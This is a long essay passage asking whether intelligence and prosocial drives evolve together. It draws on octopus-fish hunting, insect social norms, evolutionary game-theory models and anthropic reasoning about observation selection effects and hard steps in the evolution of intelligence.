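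Octopuses' most impressive cooperation is with fish. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) tracked 13 joint hunts in three dimensions, based on about 120 hours of diving off Israel. It recorded which animal moved first, and whether the others followed or that animal turned back. Goatfish did most of the exploring, but the octopus had the greatest influence on whether and when the group moved.

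The octopus benefited from hunting with goatfish. It catches hidden prey by spreading the skin between its arms over a piece of coral or rock. When it hunted alone, it did this about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for an average of 4.6 seconds each time. With the most active goatfish present, it did this only 2.4 times, but for an average of 13.8 seconds. In a separate field experiment, octopuses stayed longer over structures that contained food, so the longer attempts were probably more successful.

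The octopuses also punched some of the fish. Their main target was the blacktip grouper, which mostly waits for prey and does little of the searching. The octopuses punched less often when the group covered more ground. Sampaio and colleagues interpret the punches as a way to control partners that contribute too little.

This is sophisticated teamwork by an animal that may have had almost no practice cooperating with its own species. It fits Armstrong's account of self-interested cooperation, and nothing in it suggests that the octopus cares whether the goatfish eat. But researchers have watched only a few populations closely, and could easily have missed octopuses helping each other.

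### Ants and bees

A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain, yet bees can learn to pull a string for a reward. They can also learn "same" or "different" with one sense and apply it with another. But their cooperation is much more remarkable than their intelligence. Worker bees and ants defend the colony, collect its food and raise young that are not their own, usually without reproducing themselves.

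Powell (2023), in *Social norms and superorganisms*, argues that these colonies also have social norms. On her definition, a norm must be enforced by the community or by specialised enforcers, whatever the offender's rank and whether or not the offender is a relative. An animal that attacks only those who harm it or its young is protecting its own interests, not enforcing a norm.

She finds three kinds of enforcement in insects. When a fertile queen is present, workers attack egg-laying workers and destroy their eggs, which can be 99% effective. Workers also control what larvae eat, so that most become workers rather than queens, and they kill surplus queens that still emerge. In some ant colonies without a queen, an individual that falsely signals high status may receive a chemical mark that prompts low-ranking ants to attack it.

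Social animals cleverer than ants often do less to enforce rules within their groups. Lions hunt and fight together, but they do not punish members of the pride who let the others take the risk. In her interview with Carroll, Powell said there was little strong evidence that low-ranking chimpanzees enforce rules on everyone else. If she is right, ants are more like humans in this respect than chimpanzees are.

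Powell defines norms by what they do for a group, so her account does not require an ant to know that it is enforcing anything. She agrees that insects probably have no conception of norms, and she does not claim that they feel indignation. She would accept the term "functional social norms" for readers who want to keep "norms" for humans. She notes that Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, define norms without requiring enforcement. Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024), in *Are ants not only 'social insects', but also 'nomic insects'?*, look for signs of norms in ants.

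The choice of definition matters little to the coupling claim, which concerns motives. Powell thinks termite burial and human funerals both evolved because they reduce disease. But termites bury their dead when they detect certain chemicals, while people hold funerals because they grieve or believe in an afterlife. As with the mother bird that drives off a hawk, we cannot infer the motive from the benefit of the behaviour.

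Blubber is one specific kind of insulation, and affection, in the sense of wanting another creature to be well, is one specific way of bringing about cooperation. Intelligent beings elsewhere may have to cooperate to build anything complicated, so cooperation could recur very widely. But we couldn't infer from this that affection recurs too, just as we can't infer that an alien will have blubber from its need to keep warm.

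Intelligence doesn't explain why insects cooperate so closely, either. One traditional explanation is kinship. Male ants, bees and wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so if a queen has mated only once, her daughters share on average three-quarters of their genes with one another, but only half with their own offspring. Powell thinks this explanation fails because many queens mate several times and termites form similar colonies without this unusual genetics. She gives more weight to competition between colonies and to the advantages of raising young together. Many biologists still consider kinship essential, but both sides look for the cause in how insects breed and live.

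### The bundling fallacy

Powell used the film *Arrival* to explain a common mistake to Carroll. Its highly intelligent aliens look like giant relatives of the octopus. Powell thinks the filmmakers have just replaced one familiar animal with another, even though these aliens seem more imaginative than humans with unusual foreheads. The filmmakers assume that an octopus-like body and an octopus's intelligence would appear together elsewhere, although evolution might repeat one without the other.

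She calls this the *bundling fallacy*. Every species combines traits that might evolve on many planets with traits that depended on accidents. The fallacy is to expect the whole combination elsewhere without first asking which parts are likely to recur.

Powell's examples mostly concern bodies, but people can make the same mistake about motives if they expect another intelligent species to share the traits that accompany intelligence in humans, or at least the pleasant ones. These traits include language, a long childhood, love of one's children, loyalty to one's group and suspicion of outsiders. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence without much group life, and ants cooperate closely without large brains, so at least some of these traits can evolve separately.

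The fallacy can also make people too pessimistic. An alien with eight arms need not be solitary or throw silt at its neighbours, as an octopus might. But some traits may occur together because one helps produce the other. In her own work, Powell tries to distinguish these cases from accidental combinations. She thinks perception and learning are likely to recur, but that human technology depended on a much less likely kind of culture.

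### Intelligence or social ecology

Even if all the clever vertebrates in the table evolved intelligence independently and all have prosocial drives, it would be unclear whether intelligence produced those drives. Most of these animals also live in families or lasting pairs, raise their young slowly and deal repeatedly with the same individuals. Those conditions could produce concern for others by themselves, and could also favour intelligence.

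The overlap is probably not a coincidence. Basava and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found broad support for a link between social life and cognitive ability. Nearly all the animals in it were primates, other mammals or birds, and insects were the only invertebrates. Ma and colleagues add that in nature, animals with complicated social lives often live in complicated habitats. When one of these things changes over a lineage's evolution, the others tend to change too.

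As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that either intelligence or social ecology causes prosocial behaviour, and that we find the behaviour in 80% of lineages where the true cause is present and 20% of those where it is absent. Elephants have both possible causes, so their helpfulness is 80% likely on either explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, which favours neither. Dolphins, crows and parrots add three more ratios of 1, and fifty more clever, sociable lineages would not change the odds between the two explanations.

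An octopus that is clever, mostly solitary and never helps others would be evidence against intelligence as the cause of prosocial behaviour. The probability that such a lineage would lack prosocial behaviour is 20% if intelligence is the cause and 80% if social ecology is, which gives a ratio of one to four against intelligence. Counting ants as unintelligent but prosocial gives another ratio of one to four, so the two lineages together shift the odds towards social ecology by a factor of 16. If we instead classify ants as having no prosocial drives, they count against social ecology as a sufficient cause.

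Octopuses are hard to interpret as evidence because they differ from most intelligent vertebrates in more than being solitary. Their lives are short, their parents don't raise them, and some of them eat one another. If octopuses are indeed unkind, any of these differences could be the reason. A supporter of the claim that intelligence and concern for others are coupled could also say that octopuses aren't intelligent enough, and that such concern appears only above some higher level. That is possible, but it would leave only a few intelligent vertebrates as evidence, most of them social and all of them with a long evolutionary history of parental care.

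The evolved-minds claim holds up better here than the all-minds claim. If high intelligence usually evolves through group life, minds that evolve elsewhere may often acquire prosocial drives too, even if intelligence does not help produce them. This pattern would extend only as far as the conditions behind it, and Powell and Mariscal advise looking for the rarest of those conditions, which here might be shared care of slow-growing young. An intelligent species without that history would fall outside the pattern, as would a mind that did not evolve.

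Comparing close relatives with different social lives would help to separate the two causes. Orangutans and chimpanzees are both clever, and only chimpanzees live in large groups, but neither species made prosocial choices in the study that gave both tray and token tasks. A better test may be whether the group-living Pacific striped octopus helps its neighbours more than an equally clever solitary octopus does. If it did, that would be evidence for social ecology as a cause, from animals that never inherited a mammal's attachment to its young.

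## Models of why intelligence and cooperation evolve together

Most clever animals also live in groups, so it is hard to tell from living species what made some of them helpful. Biologists therefore also use models, in which they specify how each trait affects survival and reproduction, let natural selection act on an imaginary population, and see which traits spread together. A model can show whether a proposed cause would be enough, though not whether it was the actual cause. These models cover only natural selection, so they provide little evidence about a mind that somebody built.

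### Three causal pictures

If an octopus were as intelligent as a human but its ancestors had all lived alone, should we expect it to be kind? That depends on what, if anything, links intelligence to prosocial drives in other animals.

Intelligence may cause prosocial drives, perhaps because a mind that understands others well enough begins to care about them. Sutskever suggested roughly this. If this *intelligence-first* view is right, octopuses should be kind even though they evolved as solitary animals.

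Alternatively, social life may select for both intelligence and cooperation. Animals that live in groups benefit from keeping track of their companions and from caring about some of them, so the two traits can spread together without either causing the other. On this *common-cause* model, the octopus's ancestors never lived under the conditions that produce kindness, so its intelligence is no reason to expect it to be kind.

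On the *kindness-first* picture, prosocial drives make it possible for intelligence to evolve. A large brain takes years to grow and is of little use in that time, so perhaps it can evolve only where others will feed and teach the young. If so, an intelligent loner should hardly ever evolve. But if one did appear by some other route, it would not have needed kindness to become intelligent, so we would have no reason to expect kindness from it.

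Only the intelligence-first picture directly supports the all-minds claim, though either of the others could make the evolved-minds claim true. Several causes may also operate at once. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between cognition and sociality, but points out that living with others can also make an animal's life less uncertain, which reduces its need for cognition.

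### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many models of cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, the game that the laboratory volunteers played in the experiments on intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, gave it these payoffs:

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| You defect | 7 | 2 |

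Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises your partner's by 5, whatever your partner does. Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 2 each, instead of the 6 each they would get if both cooperated.

In those experiments, the chance of another round was 75% or 50%. The same comparison works for any chance w, again with a partner who cooperates until you defect and never afterwards. Always cooperating earns 6/(1 − w) on average, and always defecting earns 7 + 2w/(1 − w). Cooperating does at least as well when

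w ≥ (7 − 6)/(7 − 2) = 1/5.

So a player with enough foresight will cooperate with such a partner whenever the chance of another round is above 20%, even if the player gives no weight to the partner's welfare.

A player with a prosocial drive has a different reason to cooperate. Say that you value each unit your partner gains at a fraction a of a unit of your own. Cooperating is then worth 5a − 1 to you, which is positive if a is above 1/5, even if you will never meet again. If we watched a long game, we couldn't tell this player from the selfish one until the last round. The two would also act differently toward a stranger they didn't expect to meet again.

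Foresight doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect too, so two very far-sighted players who each expect the other to always defect can stay at 2 indefinitely.

### Networks that evolve by playing

McNally and colleagues tested whether games like this could make intelligence evolve. Their simulated animals were small neural networks, programs in which simple connected units pass numbers to one another. Each network received its own payoff and its partner's from the previous round, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for processing and ten for memory, and the researchers used the number of these nodes as a proxy for intelligence. A network with none of them could only always cooperate or always defect.

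McNally and colleagues simulated populations of 50 networks that played repeated games against one another every generation. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its nodes. Fitter networks had more offspring, some of which gained or lost nodes by mutation. The simulation ran for 50,000 generations, ten times with the prisoner's dilemma and ten times with the snowdrift game, in which a player does better by cooperating if its partner won't. Some cooperation therefore survives in the snowdrift game even when players meet only once.

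They measured selection for intelligence by how strongly fitness was associated with the number of nodes in each generation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection was strongest when cooperation was just beginning to rise from near zero. Among pure defectors, memory is useless because nobody is worth cooperating with. Once a few players cooperate, a network that remembers how its partner behaved can cooperate with them and refuse the rest. Later, deceivers evolved that cooperated at first and then defected, which favored networks with longer memories.

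But cooperation did not keep rising with intelligence. When nearly everyone cooperated, simple networks that always cooperated could spread, and defectors then invaded by exploiting them. Populations with more nodes cooperated somewhat less on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game the correlation was near zero (0.01). More intelligent populations still reached greater extremes of cooperation in both games.

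In this model, opportunities to cooperate produced intelligence, but intelligence didn't make the population reliably cooperative. This supports the half of the common-cause picture in which social life selects for intelligence, and it counts against the intelligence-first picture even as an account of behaviour. Results depend on the set-up, though. *Incipient Cognition Solves the Spatial Reciprocity Conundrum of Cooperation* (Vukov, Santos and Pacheco, 2011) gives players just enough cognition to tell their partners apart, and presents this as a way for cooperation to survive where it otherwise struggles.

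Neither model contains anything we could confidently call a drive. McNally and colleagues remark that the states of the memory nodes might be analogous to emotions. A network received its partner's payoff and could respond to it, but its own fitness never depended on whether it wanted its partner to do well.

### Relatives first, intelligence second

McNally and colleagues suspect that close kinship hinders the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can cooperate with everyone around them without tracking who has helped them. Dos Santos and West (2018) give kinship nearly the opposite role in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*. They wanted to explain how human ancestors kept cooperating as their groups grew larger and came to consist mostly of unrelated people.

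In their model, each individual may pay a cost to produce something that the whole group shares equally. Suppose that a group has 15 members, and that a contribution costs 0.1 and produces 1 unit of food. The contributor gets back only 1/15, or about 0.067, so among strangers contributing is a loss. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, however, so natural selection also counts what they receive, in proportion to how closely they are related. If the relatedness between members is 0.1, the effective return is

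(1/15) × (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 0.16,

which is more than the cost. Cooperation spreads.

A second trait, better cognition, now appears. It reduces its carrier's payoff by 0.05 and lets a contributor produce 2.5 extra units, perhaps by predicting what the prey will do. Its effective return is (2.5/15) × 2.4 = 0.4, so it spreads too. Once everyone has it, each contributor produces 3.5 units and personally gets back 3.5/15, or about 0.23. This is more than the 0.1 a contributor gives up, so cooperation survives even if relatedness falls to zero.

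The full model also allows synergy, in which clever contributors achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Synergy makes cooperation stable under a wider range of conditions. In simulations lasting a million generations, dos Santos and West cut relatedness to 1/100 halfway through. Populations kept cooperating if the gains from cognition were large enough. Defectors took over where cognition had not evolved and contributing brought no net benefit to the contributor.

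Cooperation among relatives has to come before intelligence in this model, which resembles the kindness-first picture, but only because cognition in the model is useful solely for group projects. Dos Santos and West acknowledge that making tools or foraging alone could also have favored intelligence. Later, among strangers, each member contributes because its own share of the benefit makes up for what it puts in, so intelligence keeps cooperation going by making kindness unnecessary.

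In another version, cleverer members can manipulate the others and take more than their fair share. Cognition then evolves even more easily, and it can spread without kinship as long as some cooperation already exists to exploit.

Based on their model, dos Santos and West expect more cooperation in more intelligent species. The primate feeding tests did not find this when brain size was used as a proxy for intelligence. However, those tests measured unprompted giving, while the model is about joint work in which skill raises the return.

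Other accounts of human evolution also hold that cooperation emerged early, but for different reasons. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to reconcile two of them. One starts with adults who could not get enough food without foraging together, and the other with infants who had to win care from several adults.

### Large brains from hard environments

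González-Forero and Gardner (2018) conclude in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* that social life may have had less to do with the human brain than the preceding discussion suggests. Their model is meant to predict the size of the human brain in kilograms, unlike the correlations between brain size and group size across primates.

Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn and remember skills that bring in more energy. But a kilogram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, so the skills that extra brain tissue supports have to bring in enough energy to make up for this. She faces four kinds of challenge, and González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of them to see which one produced adults with human-sized brains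 and bodies.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% |
| Competition between groups | Two individuals against two others | 10% |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a rival | 0% |

This mix gives an adult brain of 1.28 kg, against an observed average of 1.31 kg for women. The percentages are shares of the challenges an individual meets, not measures of how much each type contributed to brain growth. Only the ecological challenges enlarged the brain. Cooperation made it smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills instead of acquiring her own. Competition between individuals either produced brains too large for the body or stopped growth altogether, because a bigger brain brought little advantage when rivals' brains grew as well.

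If this is right, a species can become highly intelligent mainly by dealing with nature, which weakens the common-cause picture for humans considerably, but not completely. González-Forero and Gardner note that 40% of the challenges still involved working with someone, which could have made human thinking more cooperative without making the brain bigger.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because González-Forero and Gardner chose the four shares to match only two measurements, adult brain size and adult body size. Since the shares must add up to 100%, three of them could vary freely. The model could still have failed, because no mix produced human-sized brains and bodies unless learning remained highly beneficial as skills accumulated. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible by giving skilled people more to learn. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up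 human brain evolution*, welcomes the method but points out that the model leaves out the dynamics of culture, that some of its results are sensitive to details, and that the model has no clear significance for intelligence in other species.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the same model through evolutionary time, starting from ancestors with australopithecine-sized brains. The brain evolved to human size even though selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Under hard ecological conditions, and when learning continued to bring benefits, females who developed larger brains also tended to have more follicles later in life, so brain size rose as a by-product. The absence of direct selection on brain size is partly a consequence of the model's assumptions,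 because survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model with fossils. The model's path for *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, but its Neanderthals reach full brain size too early, and its *Homo habilis* brain swings implausibly between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. The paper also notes that human brain growth is effectively a single data point, so whatever enlarged the brains of other primates may not have enlarged ours.

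One requirement of the model does fit the kindness-first picture. In the model, a human-sized brain evolves only if the mother or other adults provide substantial care, because a child's brain needs energy long before the child has the skills to obtain it. An intelligent species may therefore need some concern for its young, or at least behaviour that keeps them fed, but it wouldn't have to extend this to anyone else's young.

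### Kindness to insiders, hostility to outsiders

Social life can also select for kindness that is limited to one's own group. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) use the term *parochial altruism* for a willingness to bear costs for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. They asked how it could evolve, since both traits seem to be disadvantages.

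The simulation had 20 groups of 26 adults, with one gene for altruism and another for parochialism. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the group to share, so it gets back less than a tenth of what it gave up. A parochial individual misses the benefits of peaceful dealings with outsiders. Selfish, tolerant members therefore do best within any group, and selection there works against both altruism and parochialism.

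War can reverse this. When a meeting between two groups turns hostile, only parochial altruists fight, because the others are unwilling to risk their lives for the group or not hostile to outsiders. The chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' proportions of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid a damaging battle. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other are fighters, the chance is 40%. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the notes on the model's program, gives the larger force a 70% chance of winning such a war, with a draw otherwise. About 14% of the fighters on both sides die, some of the losing group die too, and the winners' offspring take the empty places.

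Every individual in the model started out tolerant and selfish. Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have evolved without the other, but together they caused the wars that made both traits advantageous.

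The individuals in this model have no intelligence, so the model alone can't link kindness to intelligence. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) offers a possible link. In its models, the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups and later become useful against nature. An intelligent species with that history might be devoted to its own members and dangerous to everyone else, including us.

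It is unclear how far this applies to humans. Choi and Bowles acknowledged that there was no evidence for the genes they had imagined. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible, although people might still acquire such attitudes through culture. Their five studies, with 1,121 participants, measured altruism separately from bias against outsiders. Among fans of two rival German football clubs, those who were both altruistic and biased against outsiders were the most willing to pay to help their own side at the other's expense.

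However, altruism and bias against outsiders did not usually go together. In the German and American samples, more altruistic people tended to be less biased (the correlations between altruism and even-handedness were roughly 0.4 to 0.6). Among the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight their neighbours, the two were unrelated. Those living near the hostile border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those living further away, but no more biased against the enemy. Group conflict may well encourage kindness to insiders, but people can evidently be kind without being biased against outsiders.

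### Reasons to cooperate beyond Earth

The case for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't rely on facts about genes, brains or planets. Even if prosocial drives depended on accidents of life on Earth, intelligent beings elsewhere might discover the same reasons to cooperate. The octopus with no social past could work them out too, if it came to live among others. This is a serious argument for expecting cooperative behaviour from unfamiliar minds, but it holds only under three conditions.

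The players must deal with each other repeatedly. With the payoffs above, the chance of another round has to be at least 1 in 5, and higher if the temptation to defect is greater.

The players must also have comparable power, or at least enough to hurt each other. Humans, for example, have generally not felt bound to bargain with chickens. The selfish player cooperates because defecting would reduce its later payoffs from 6 to 2 a round. If it were strong enough to take 6 a round from a partner who had stopped cooperating, it would lose nothing by defecting, however long the game went on.

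Finally, each player must be able to see what the other does. Suppose there is an even chance of another round and your partner only sometimes notices when you defect. Cooperating is then better only if your partner notices at least a quarter of your defections. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) argues that reciprocal help between unrelated animals is rare because intentions are hard to detect, especially when it pays to deceive. Intelligence could make intentions easier or harder to detect, since it improves both detection and deception, as it did among McNally and colleagues' networks.

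Members of an intelligent species living side by side would often meet these conditions, wherever they evolved. This gives the evolved-minds claim some support as a claim about behaviour. But a much more powerful species that passed a weaker one's planet only once would meet none of the conditions.

Even where all three conditions hold, a mind could get the benefits of cooperation through calculation or contracts, without a prosocial drive. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that such substitutes for kindness are likely.

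## What observers would see whatever the truth

Everyone who has studied the link between intelligence and kindness belongs to an intelligent species with prosocial drives. This may be a coincidence, but if a species needs both traits to study the link, every investigator will belong to a species that has both, even if most intelligent species elsewhere lack prosocial drives. Philosophers call this kind of bias an observation selection effect, and it arises because nobody can gather data where there are no observers.

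### The net and the mousetrap

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life by casting a net and examining what comes up. In Eddington's account, which the history of mathematics site MacTutor reproduces, the man concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. When an onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which the net isn't made to catch, the man replies that anything his net can't catch isn't fish.

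Eddington used the net to represent our senses and intellect in a point about physics, but the man's two conclusions also show that a selection effect can ruin one inference without affecting another. The mesh guarantees a catch of long creatures, so he can't use their length to infer anything about the rest of the sea. It doesn't sort creatures by whether they have gills. His second conclusion is still wrong, because whales don't have gills, but the mesh didn't cause that error. The coupling claim depends heavily on whether selection guarantees that the minds we observe have prosocial drives, as the mesh guarantees length, or doesn't sort minds by those drives, as the mesh doesn't sort creatures by gills.

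The physicist Brandon Carter gives a similar example in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Something is eating the wheat in a barn, and we don't know whether it is mostly mice or mostly rats. We set a trap that is too small for a rat, and it catches a mouse. Unless mice are very rare, the trap would have caught one on either theory, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the catch is little evidence for mice over rats.

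Carter applied the same reasoning to life on Earth. Whether life is common or extremely rare on habitable planets, we are certain to find it on our own, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would be much better evidence that life is common, since our existence doesn't depend on it.

### Ten people or a thousand

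Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact anyone else. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

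Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from your reference class of observers, which here is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You then learn that your number is 10 or lower. If the coin landed heads, everyone has such a number, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people do. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

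Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also weight each outcome by how many observers it creates. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your number you should think tails is a hundred times as likely. Seeing your number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of a hundred, and the two effects cancel.

| Rule | Before you see your room number | After you learn it is 10 or lower |
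|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even odds | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | Even odds |

### Why our own intelligence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom used these rules to examine an argument from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that engineers can probably build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. The argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom therefore compared the hypothesis that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10^1000 does.

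Every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely. If the reference class is humans, or evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two hypotheses, as long as the universe is big enough for intelligence to appear somewhere even if it rarely evolves. The mere fact that we evolved can't show that intelligence evolves easily.

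Echolocation is different, because human ancestors didn't need it. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding bats on Earth should make us think the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman says it is sensible to infer from bats that sonar isn't ridiculously hard to evolve, but he considers the same inference from humans to intelligence suspect.

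Observers like us could exist even if no animals outside the human line had become clever, so the intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence against many of the ways evolving a mind might have been hard, particularly after the first nervous systems appeared. Shulman and Bostrom still see gaps in this evidence. An octopus's way of thinking might be impossible to build up to a human level, just as a chess program can't easily learn other tasks. There may also be a very improbable step between a crow's abilities and ours.

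The absence of other human-level species on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence rarely evolves. Humans have caused many extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If civilisations usually do the same, most will find no equals on their own planet even if intelligence like theirs evolves easily.

SIA leads to a very different answer. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it is hard. Someone who began with even odds should therefore think the easy case 10^1000 times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard in this sense.

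But SIA counts only observers whose experiences match ours, so it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly nearly everywhere, fewer observers might be in that position. SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one.

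Some people reject Carter's ratio of 1 without relying on SIA. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes an objection by Whitmire, who thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began. That probability was higher if life starts easily, so life's existence is evidence that it does. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that an observer's survival can be informative even if the observer could not have seen anything else. In the usual example, a firing squad shoots at a prisoner and every shot misses. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but would be foolish not to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

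However, the prisoner existed before the shots and might have died, whereas nobody was waiting to find out whether life would begin on Earth. This difference seems important, but it doesn't settle what we should treat as already known when we calculate the probabilities.

### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

We may learn more from how long intelligence took to appear than from the fact that it appeared. When Carter wrote, evolution on Earth had taken about 4 billion years and the Sun was expected to shine for about 10 billion in all. Evolution and the Sun's burning of hydrogen have little to do with each other, so he saw no reason for them to take similar amounts of time.

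Unrelated processes rarely take such similar lengths of time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) compares the Earth's one-year orbit with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides. Only 38 of these half-lives are between 0.1 and 10 years.

If evolution usually produced observers much faster than stars burn out, we should probably have appeared on a younger Earth. If it usually took much longer, most stars would burn out before observers appeared, and the few exceptions would tend to come late. Carter concluded that the second possibility fits what we see, so civilisations like ours are probably very rare.

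He attributed this to a small number of *hard steps*, changes that are necessary for observers to evolve but would usually take longer than the time available. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets where they are all completed, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway through for one hard step and 80% of the way through for four.

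Carter thought our evolution had probably required only one or two very unlikely steps, since the Sun was about halfway through its life. Later estimates gave the Earth only another billion years or so of habitability, which puts us about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period and allows for more steps. Seven would be somewhat surprising, since the chance of completing them this early is about 0.8⁷, or 21%.

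We can't infer how hard each step in the evolution of intelligence was from the history of a planet where every step succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. In the cases we hear about, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have opened in about 15 minutes. The early start of life on Earth presents the same problem. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites work showing that this single case is compatible with life being either almost certain or astronomically unlikely to start, and that our conclusion depends mostly on our prior beliefs.

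Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for our arrival to have been delayed. Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth's environment could not have supported us earlier. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably supplied that for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. Perhaps each major change happened fairly readily once the environment allowed it.

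The proposed hard steps, such as the origin of complex cells, look improbable because they seem to have happened only once. But Mills and colleagues point out that other lineages may have made the same changes and then died out without leaving recognisable traces. Or the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available space and prevented others from following, much as humans may have done to close relatives such as Neanderthals.

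Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and it still has defenders. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson grants that any one of these changes might have been delayed until conditions were right. But the gaps between the big changes are roughly equal to each other and to the time the Earth has left. We would expect this pattern from hard steps, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

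Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas by adding a delay after some of the hard steps, while the planet changes. If the habitable period is T and the delays add up to D, the last step now comes on average at

(nT + D)/(n + 1).

With T at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, two hard steps give 4.3 billion years and three give 4.65 billion. Humans appeared after about 4.56 billion, so the best estimate is two or three steps, compared with four without the delays. Watson also suggests testing for hard steps by looking for planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours. Astronomers should almost never find one if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, but such planets should be common if there were no hard steps.

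If Mills and colleagues are right, the timing of our arrival is no longer a reason to think that minds like ours are rare. The selection effect would remain, because observers would find intelligence on their own planet either way. Their explanation for events that happened only once is also relevant to the coupling claim, which they don't discuss. A clever but callous relative of humans might have died out, or might never have had room to evolve, so its absence today is weak evidence that it was unlikely to evolve.

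### Applying the argument to drives

Shulman and Bostrom asked how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, but their reasoning also applies to prosocial drives. If only prosocial species can produce investigators, perhaps because science depends on people willingly sharing knowledge, then investigators will find prosocial drives in their own species whether intelligence and kindness go together generally or only in unusual lineages such as ours. As with the length of Eddington's fish, selection would guarantee the observation. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so even perfect proof that humans are kind wouldn't support the claim that intelligence and kindness generally go together.

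Prosocial drives may not be necessary for science. Carter warned against concluding that a trait is essential for higher development just because we have it. He joked that if we had hatched with wings, we would think no species could be advanced without them. If callous species can do science too, then observers need not have prosocial drives, and human kindness is evidence about other minds, though only a single observation.

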